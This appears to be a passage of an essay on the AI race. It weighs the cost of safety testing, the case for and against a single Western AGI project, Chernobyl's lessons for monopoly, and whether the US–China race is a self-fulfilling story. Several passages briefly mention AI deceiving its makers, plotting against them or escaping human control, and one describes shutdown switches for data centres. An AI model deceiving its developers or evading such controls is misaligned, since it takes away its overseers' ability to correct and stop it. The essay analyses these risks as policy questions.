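How strongly rivals tempt each other to cut corners depends on the safety-speed trade-off, meaning how much progress a developer gives up for a given gain in safety. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that developers would give up very little. He puts safety testing at about $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would add more than testing, and suggested a total of 1 per cent. He estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much computing power as China, so a 1 per cent loss would reduce that to 9.9 times. He considers the effect so small that it might even be positive, for example if stronger security stopped rivals from stealing research.

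Krishnan replies that nobody can separate safety rules from the rest of a company's work in this way. He compares them to the legal department at Facebook, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. He thinks it slows the business by far more than its 2.5 per cent share of the staff, because everyone else has to wait for its approval, though he grants that the lawyers probably prevent enough trouble to justify the delay. He also fears that rules would put off the young engineers whom AI companies most want to hire. One of his readers answered that the strong researchers he knew mostly wanted to build AI with some care, and that many had chosen Anthropic.

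Alexander answered that his 1 per cent already included this friction, but neither of them measured it. On a project that would otherwise take a year, a 1 per cent delay is less than four days and a 10 per cent delay is more than five weeks. Five weeks could matter a great deal if the race were close and highly decisive.

Alexander supports safety rules, but if he is right that safety is cheap, developers gain little by skimping on it, and the argument that competition causes a race to the bottom is much weaker. Krishnan is wary of the rules, yet his claim that friction is expensive, if right, gives every developer a strong reason to avoid it unless its rivals face the same friction. The market optimist has to rely on the part of safety work that customers want anyway.

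Alexander's 1 per cent also covers only testing, and some proposals would burden developers far more. Gan's common rule stretched an 18-month takeoff to 69 months by slowing research itself. Someone could agree with Alexander about the cost of testing and still think that competition prevents the slowdown that would matter most.

### Whether the race is faster than society would want

Matthew Barnett raised a more radical objection in May 2025, in comments on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many contributors worry about AI. He accepted that competition speeds up AI and adds some risk, but denied that society would gain much from a slower pace.

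Barnett starts from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the people who gain from faster AI also face the danger of extinction. They should therefore speed up only until the added danger outweighs the added benefit. Factory owners can pollute a river without being harmed themselves, but engineers and investors who cause an extinction die in it too, and their shares become worthless. Most of the benefits, such as higher incomes and better medicine, also reach everyone. So Barnett thinks developers weigh roughly the same risks and benefits as society would. He also notes that some pressures slow AI too much, since politicians can take the credit for a restriction while everyone bears the harm from delay. On his account, developers hurry mainly because they think the danger is smaller, or the benefits larger, than their critics do.

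An example with invented numbers shows where this could go wrong. Suppose a faster pace gives every person benefits worth $8,000 but adds 0.1 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying. If each person values their own life at $10 million, the added risk costs them $10,000, which is more than the benefit, so society should refuse. An executive who gained only what everyone gains would refuse as well, as Barnett says. But if the faster pace also raised the value of the executive's shares by more than $2,000, the executive would do better by accepting. Very rich people presumably value their lives at more than $10 million, and executives may care about other people's lives too, but stakes in these companies run to billions of dollars.

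Another commenter pressed this point, arguing that a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on each sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 per cent. Barnett conceded that a slight lead can make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profit, but he doubted that such incentives push the pace far beyond what society would choose. As a test, he suggested that developers who really wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone would be lobbying for international limits while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying. Sixteen months later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and the heads of several rival companies agreed. By Barnett's own test this counts against him, though endorsing an essay commits a company to much less than lobbying for a binding limit.

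## The case that a single developer would be no safer

If competition pushes AI developers to hurry, one remedy is to have only one developer. In race models, a lone developer is usually the safest of all, because it has nobody to outrun. But merging the developers would also change how the project dealt with China, how hard its work was to steal and how much power its leaders held. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, weighs these effects against one another. Forethought is a research group that studies how society could handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson use "Western" to mean mostly American. They count only a single project as centralisation, so a government licensing every large training run at five companies would count as regulation.

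### What a merger would change

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still race each other. A government could also hold several companies to common rules, so a merger should also be compared with a regulated race. A merger would also end whatever race to the top exists. Rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and a lone developer has less reason to do either.

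How a single American project would affect the race with China depends on how far ahead the United States is. A country with a long lead can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous, so a faster American project might make the race less intense. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is six months and that pooling every American company's computing power adds another six. The project could then pause for up to a year before China caught up. But if China responds by pooling its own computing power and also gains six months, the lead is back to six, and both countries reach the dangerous stage earlier than they would have. The American project might not speed up at all, because bureaucracy could slow it and China could cut off its supply of chips by blockading Taiwan. Its leaders might also find a pause politically impossible if they had won their funding by promising to beat China.

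Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to guard, more money for security and better access to government security services. It would also be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it sooner and harder. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but they can't tell whether this would make up for the stronger motive to steal them. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, though they say they are not security experts.

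Hadshar and Davidson worry most about power, and think a single project would make a coup easier. Competing companies sell their best systems because they would lose customers if they held them back, but a lone project could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing, such as a model secretly built to serve one person. The project would also work more closely with the President's administration than any one of several companies could. The government could limit what the project was allowed to do and require it to share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. But a powerful project might ignore these policies, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive.

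They conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

That best guess depends a good deal on how likely someone thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Suppose a merger would cut that chance by a quarter but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 40 per cent should favour the merger, because it would cut that risk by ten points, while someone who puts it at 8 per cent should oppose it, because the cut would be only two points. Hadshar and Davidson have not modelled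 this trade-off, and they list it among the ways they could be wrong.

Some people think the question doesn't matter because training will become too expensive for more than one AI project to continue. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both still make money. Governments could also stop a leader from pulling away, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

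### More projects, more chances of failure

Critics of this analysis object that every extra project is another chance to build a system that nobody can control. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and one such system is enough for a catastrophe, then five projects bring a risk of about 23 per cent. The risk grows with the number of projects even if nobody hurries, so this argument is separate from the one about racing.

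In practice, the projects' chances of failure are not independent. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect all five projects at once. If the projects always failed together, five would be no more dangerous than one. The number of attempts also matters. A single project that trained ten models would make as many attempts as five companies that trained two each, so a merger reduces this danger only if the merged project makes fewer attempts or takes more care with each.

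More projects also mean more chances to learn how to control AI systems. One developer might find a reliable method and share it, or prove that ordinary training produces models that plot against their makers, which would give rivals a strong reason to change course. In theory, having two of five projects solve the problem could be better than having a single project with a 40 per cent chance of solving it. But that holds only if the two successful projects can protect everyone from the other three. If a single uncontrolled system could design a weapon that no friendly system could stop, the two successes would not help. Companies also have commercial reasons not to share valuable discoveries.

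The balance may change over time. Today's models can't cause a catastrophe of that kind unaided, so the benefit of more people working on the problem probably outweighs the extra risk. That might reverse once models could design such weapons, which would be a reason to have several projects now and fewer later. But a government would then have to merge the developers when they were most powerful.

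The same arithmetic applies to theft. Suppose a spy agency would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. If it spread its effort across three projects and had a 30 per cent chance with each, it would have a 66 per cent chance of stealing from at least one. Hadshar and Davidson hope that the government can protect several companies, but each company would have to be considerably more secure than a single project would.

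### Whether one project could stop

Another advantage of a single project is that one decision could halt it. When five companies compete, each needs some assurance that the others will stop too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the American government should centralise AI development, but sets out what a government project would need in order to stop in time.

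She recommends that technical staff report on a model's dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind it grows by a set amount, and whenever it shows one of a list of specified abilities. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe, and a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission. She also says warnings would have to travel quickly, and cites an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

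Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. The reasons for founding such a project could make carelessness more likely. She notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. A board could still stop a project founded for that purpose, but it would be blocking the work Congress had funded.

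An international project might find it easier to stop, because no one government would own it. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes one in *An international project to develop AGI*. His model is Intelsat, an organisation that several governments set up to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and its members would ban the largest training runs outside it. The ban would give the project a monopoly, at least for a time, so it could slow down during the most dangerous period. MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months each could do a great deal of good.

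The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Half the computing power would sit outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept these switches and suggests a weaker version, in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

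He has also become less sure that such a project is a good idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the alignment problem. If both happen, a monopoly would concentrate power while gaining time that nobody needs. His second reason is close to Rinehart's case for the market, which is notable because he designed a monopoly himself.

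### When slower is more dangerous

Most arguments for a single project assume that slower development is safer, but whether it is depends on how the danger builds up. Some dangers accumulate the longer a technology exists. For example, criminals can misuse a released model on any day, and spies can steal its weights. Other dangers come with each step of progress, such as the first training run that produces a model able to deceive its makers.

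Suppose AI has to pass through three dangerous stages. Racing developers spend 10 months on each and a lone developer spends 20. The numbers are invented, and the table shows the chance of a catastrophe by the end:

| How the danger builds up | Racing developers | Lone developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 26% | 45% |
| 10% a stage | 27% | 27% |
| 10% a stage, halved if developers spend 10 extra months on safety research | 27% | 14% |

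If each month of development adds danger, a lone developer that takes twice as long is safer only if the extra time cuts the average monthly danger by more than half. If the danger comes from each stage of development, however long it takes, delay does nothing by itself and only safety work helps. This matters for a merger because a government project might be slow for reasons unrelated to safety. A project that spent the extra 10 months waiting for approvals would leave the world exposed for longer and learn little from the delay.

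Gan's model, which includes both kinds of danger, favours delay because safety knowledge builds up quickly. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner started from the opposite end and asked when faster progress would be safer. In the simplest model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology. If *A* is that level and *δ*(*A*) is the danger per year at that level, the total danger over all time is

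*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

and the chance that civilisation survives is e^(−*X*). Doubling the speed of progress through a dangerous level halves what that level adds to the total. Stopping is the worst choice, because the danger at the current level then continues for ever. If it were 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and a chance of less than 1 per cent of surviving 5,000.

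Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second reason for speed. Richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the danger may rise and then fall as technology advances, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In their model, a planner makes this choice for everyone. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that even rich countries may buy dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Competition between states could therefore undo the effect that makes growth safe in the model.

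The simple result also requires all technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model what can happen if it does not, using protective measures that improve with time alone, however fast other technology advances. The danger at each moment is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total danger is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, the total danger is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A race in AI capabilities looks more like this model than like a general acceleration if safety research can't speed up to match. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a head start of several years for protective technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

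Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when the danger comes from experiments themselves, speed makes no difference if each one carries a fixed risk, because faster progress only brings the same experiments forward. Faster progress is riskier if the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. The 2025 version of their *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of growth "is typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. But the safest rate could be above zero and still well below the current one, so the result rules out a permanent halt, not a slower pace.

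AI could also break the link between wealth and safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce extinction risk. In that scenario, faster growth raises the risk.

Whether a single developer would be safer depends on how it uses the time it gains from having no competitors. The case for a single developer is strongest if the worst dangers come from training new systems and the developer studies each one before building the next. It is weakest if the worst dangers come from systems already in use, or if the developer moves slowly without using the extra time to study its systems.

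### How much quality a monopolist provides

A lone developer would also have different reasons to make its products good. The economist Michael Spence found in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist may provide too much or too little quality. Improving a product benefits society if the improvement is worth more to all the buyers together than it costs. But a monopolist that charges everyone the same price considers how much more it can charge without losing sales, which depends on the buyer closest to not buying.

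Suppose half the users of an AI model are hospitals, which would pay 30 for it, and half are students, who would pay 20. A monopolist charges 20 and sells to both. A safety improvement would cost 3 per user and is worth 6 to each hospital and 2 to each student, an average of 4. Society would gain 1 per user, but the monopolist can raise its price by only 2 before the students leave, so it does not make the improvement.

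If the hospitals were the reluctant buyers, the monopolist could make the opposite mistake. Suppose students would pay 30 and hospitals 20. A different improvement costs 4 and is worth 1 to each student and 5 to each hospital. Its average value is 3, so it costs society more than it is worth. The monopolist makes it anyway, because it can then raise its price by 5.

Spence compared the two choices at the same level of sales, but a monopolist usually also sells less than society would want. His result undercuts any certainty that monopoly makes products safer or that it makes them worse.

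It also applies poorly to catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who are not customers. A single developer would bear all of the harm to AI companies that rivals would have shared, but not the harm to the public. In the payoff table at the start, a single owner is careful because it gains nothing from haste. If haste brought in revenue sooner, or pleased a government that wanted results, the owner would weigh that gain only against its own losses.

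### The reactor that nobody competed to build

The Soviet Union's civil nuclear industry had no commercial rivals. In 1966 the government approved a plan to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1977, including 8 from RBMK reactors. One ministry was responsible for the reactor's design and another for running the plants. An RBMK reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised its view of the causes in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, which reprints the findings of a Soviet commission.

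The most serious flaw was in the system for stopping the reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the reaction. Below the absorbing part, most RBMK rods had a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When operators lowered a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The IAEA thinks this effect was probably a decisive factor in the accident.

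Engineers had measured the effect in late 1983, when they started up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The institute in charge of the science warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and proposed better control rods and limits on how many rods operators could withdraw. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and said he would change the design. He did not, and nobody imposed the limits. According to the IAEA, there was a widespread view that the conditions that made the effect dangerous would never arise.

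In 1975 an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactive material. The official explanation was a badly made fuel channel, but according to the Soviet commission, the experts who reviewed the reactor's safety afterwards understood that its design was to blame. The people who ran the other RBMK plants did not learn this. New rules required operators to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but according to an account in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was there to help them spread power evenly and did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

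The regulator was poorly placed to object. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, and it approved the safety report for Chernobyl's later reactors in 1975. After the accident, Soviet officials blamed the staff. Valery Legasov, a senior scientist at the institute that had supervised the science, told reporters that the designer's only fault was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Within six weeks of the explosion, the authorities had announced changes, including keeping most of the rods partly inside the core. Engineers later fitted a shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds.

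The Soviet case shows that developers can neglect safety without pressure from rivals. The industry had production targets rather than competitors, and the commission found that designers had judged the emergency system by how well it kept electricity flowing. The case also supports Hadshar and Davidson's worry that too few outsiders would be able to expose a fault. A rival reactor company might have publicised the flaw, although companies in a competitive industry also hide defects.

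But one accident can't show how often monopolies fail, or that a Soviet industry with several competing firms would have done better. The country had no free press or independent courts, so the secrecy may have come from the political system more than from the monopoly. The industry also faced rivalry, because the ministry that designed the reactors also made the country's nuclear weapons. The IAEA put much of the blame on the lack of a strong, independent regulator. A government could give a single AI project such a regulator, though the regulator would have to overrule a project the government was paying for.

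## The case that the race is largely a story that makes itself true

China was central to the debate over a single Western project. Many American officials and executives assume that China is in the same race. Some researchers think this was mostly a story at first, and that the story could cause the race it describes.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge University, made an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the risks of a real race alongside those of the race narrative, the public description of AI development as a contest that one side will win. A developer that wrongly believes it is in a race has the same reason to cut corners as one that is right. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, took up the point and argued that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether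 a mere narrative or a harsh reality". But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter arguing that the race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He accepts that the two countries are rivals, but he calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a fiction. He thinks the fiction is dangerous because people who believe it will give up safety for speed, and because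 China might come to believe it too.

### How a belief can start a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that fear of a rival could start a race that neither side wants. Suppose a state is also slightly worse off racing alone than if neither raced, because a needless race adds danger. With invented numbers, it gets:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
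| It races | 2 | 1 |

The state's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will race, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7. If it sees a 60 per cent chance, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4.

The state does better to race if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. A speech or an intelligence report that raised its estimate from 30 to 60 per cent would therefore make it race, although nothing about its rival had changed. The rival would then have good reason to race too, and each would get 1 when it could have had 3. Each government could also cite the other's behaviour as proof that it had been right.

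But talk affects whether states race only if the advantage from winning is modest. If the winner could dominate the world, each state would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, so persuading the two governments of each other's good intentions would not help. Someone who believes that a lead in AI would be decisive can therefore agree that China is not racing now and still expect it to start.

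The states in the table also agree about what they stand to win, but Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that real officials do not. Some expect superintelligence and a permanent advantage. Others think that is fantasy but see AI as an important technology in a tense rivalry. Both groups may support the same measures for different reasons. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed vastly about how destructive the weapons were.

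### From words to policy

In the version of the argument about governments, one side first announces that it is racing. The White House did this in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance". Arbel and Tokson also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

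The other side then treats the announcement as evidence of hostile intent. China could cite actions as well as speeches, because in October 2022 the United States restricted its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review) that American policymakers first worried about misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on China, partly because they feared what it might do if it reached AGI first. If he is right, belief in a race helped produce a policy that hurt China whether or not China was racing.

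Nobody can directly observe how Chinese leaders interpreted this, but role-playing exercises give some idea of the danger. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which people play governments and AI companies. Its organisers came to worry that a state that thought it was losing might attack before its rival could deploy a decisive system. China's players usually prioritised AI safety, and took it at least as seriously as the United States' players did. Players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. The players were guessing how Beijing would act, so the exercise is weak evidence of what its leaders would do.

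In the third step, both sides speed up. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States tightens its controls to stay ahead and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. According to a 2025 article in Phenomenal World, the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. China has also announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and has reportedly warned its leading AI experts against travelling to the United States.

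This is the weakest part of the argument, because China might have done much of it anyway. In 2017, five years before the chip controls, it set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The United States has not behaved like a country determined to win a race. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, takes such decisions as a sign that American policy is inconsistent.

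Finally, advocates of caution lose ground in both capitals. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In Washington in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders shared a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservative critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race also reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

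One remark at a conference cannot show that China's safety advocates lost any decision. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity". The two governments were considering official talks about AI earlier in 2026, and by September they had agreed to hold them. Race talk may make cooperation harder, but evidently has not made it impossible.

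### Whether China is racing to AGI

The case that China is running a different race starts with its published plans. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it is meant to spread a technology through industry, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions general AI but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it.

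The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that overtakes people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

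The government's actions mostly match its words. It has not concentrated the country's computing power, as a serious state programme to build AGI would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. They add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are probably inadequate for building it. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. Building such a system is a very different research programme from training ever larger language models.

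The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer argues that their spending is small by American standards. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But this compares a start-up with the best-funded AI company in the world. Alibaba is a very large business that can pay for research out of its own profits, so fundraising totals are a poor guide to what it can spend.

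Chinese models also give American companies reason to worry about their lead. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, judged in January that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were catching up, and that the best American and Chinese models already differed little on everyday work such as translating documents or writing routine code. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute rejects the idea of a race with a clear end, but describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and well placed to follow closely if an American company built superintelligence.

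Older official language from China also sounds much like racing. In *AGI*, a set of slides on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted China's aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Rendall and his co-authors, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

Much of the evidence comes from the same small group, which should make a reader cautious. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote, and Rendall and his co-authors quote him. Sheehan's reading of Chinese policy provides some independent support, as does the Foreign Affairs essay, which describes several contests with no single finish line.

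The second is that a country may hold back because it has no choice. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says China emphasises everyday uses partly because it is short of advanced chips and money, so betting on scale would make little sense for its companies. If she is right, China's restraint might end when the shortage does. A supporter of chip controls could cite the same facts as proof that the controls work.

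There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese state had no publicly visible crash programme to build AGI, and that several Chinese companies want to build it anyway. The first point counts against the story told in Washington. The second means that an American developer deciding when to release a model has Chinese competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also think that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China to justify it. On their account, someone who stops believing in the national race should still worry about the commercial one.

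### The missile gap

The United States has acted on a mistaken view of a rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready to fire in 1960, and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, fed American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

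American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union that August. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had only four missiles ready to fire, while the United States had dozens.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, but the administration still expanded its missile programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union also built quickly in the 1960s, and by 1972 it had about 1,600 land-based missiles to America's 1,054.

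The false estimate caused only part of the buildup. Work on the Minuteman had started under President Eisenhower, who doubted the missile gap, and the air force wanted many more missiles than it got. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the correction came too late to undo the estimate's political effects, since Kennedy had already won an election promising to close the gap.

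Something like the inflated estimate has happened in AI. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China proposed such a project for the United States.

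The comparison fails when it comes to counting. Satellites could photograph launch pads, and four missiles were plainly fewer than 500. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise. Computing power is perhaps the nearest equivalent, and America is far ahead on that measure. But chip counts measure capacity, while the argument about China is mostly about intentions, which photographs could not have settled in 1961 either.

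### When a technology is a race

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that most technologies are races. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between countries. Today every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers followed much the same course.

Alexander thinks AI is normally more like stealth bombers than nuclear weapons, because a country two years behind still has models, though worse ones. A country either had nuclear weapons or did not, but when the United States developed stealth bombers, its rivals still had planes that were somewhat easier to detect.

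Alexander allows two exceptions. First, if AI that nobody can control might destroy humanity, it matters whether careful developers build AI that powerful before careless ones do. But their being first helps only if they know how to control it, and when he wrote, nobody did. Second, AI could become a race if it started to improve itself so quickly that a lead of six months turned overnight into a lead of centuries. He was sceptical of this because computing power limits how fast systems can improve. Rendall and his co-authors think an early stage of this self-improvement may already have begun, since AI agents now do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI.

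A gain that rapid would also leave no time to check whether the system still did what its makers wanted, so the second exception makes winning more dangerous. Alexander argues that people are inconsistent when they dismiss worries about control on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology, then refuse any delay because the country must win.

Some of the Trump administration's statements fit this description. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That is a contest for market share, in which a country can fall behind one year and recover the next. A pause for testing might lose the country some sales, but it could not threaten its independence, and officials need a danger that large to justify treating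 every delay as intolerable.

*The Great AI Game*, a July 2026 report from the Austrian institute oiip, disagrees. It describes the contest as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and says the best models, computing power and talent are what matter. These could reinforce one another, because better models attract money for more chips. But Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with about a seventh of America's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a contest in which the leader takes everything.

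### What safety advocates have said about the race

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe hold beliefs that fit Alexander's two exceptions fairly well, so they can speak of a race without contradicting themselves. Some of them have done much to spread the idea.

In 2015, before they founded OpenAI, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if nobody could stop the development of AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Within about five years, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace had left to found Anthropic. Both groups of founders had a reason to think another developer would make things safer, but each new company also added a competitor. Gan's model, in which more racing developers mean more danger, treats all developers alike, so it leaves out the founders' main argument, that their company would be more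 careful.

Safety advocates also influenced government. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the 2022 chip controls partly to Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Oxford institute that produced *Racing to the Precipice*. He and two later White House advisers had worked at a Washington research centre partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine had little to gain from reporting this.

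Two essays from 2024 took the idea to a wider audience. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the growth model in the last section, wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China could still compete for it. He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente" of allied democracies that would scale up AI quickly and deny its rivals advanced chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they became democratic, or face a stronger military if they did not. In 2026 Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

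They reply that Chinese companies train strong models whatever Americans write in essays, and that a developer that ignored them could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Aschenbrenner adds that a "healthy lead" is itself a form of safety, since it leaves time for extra alignment work. Alexander accepts a weaker version. He would prefer every developer to adopt a solution to the control problem once somebody finds it, and thinks the second-best outcome is for the developers who have it to win.

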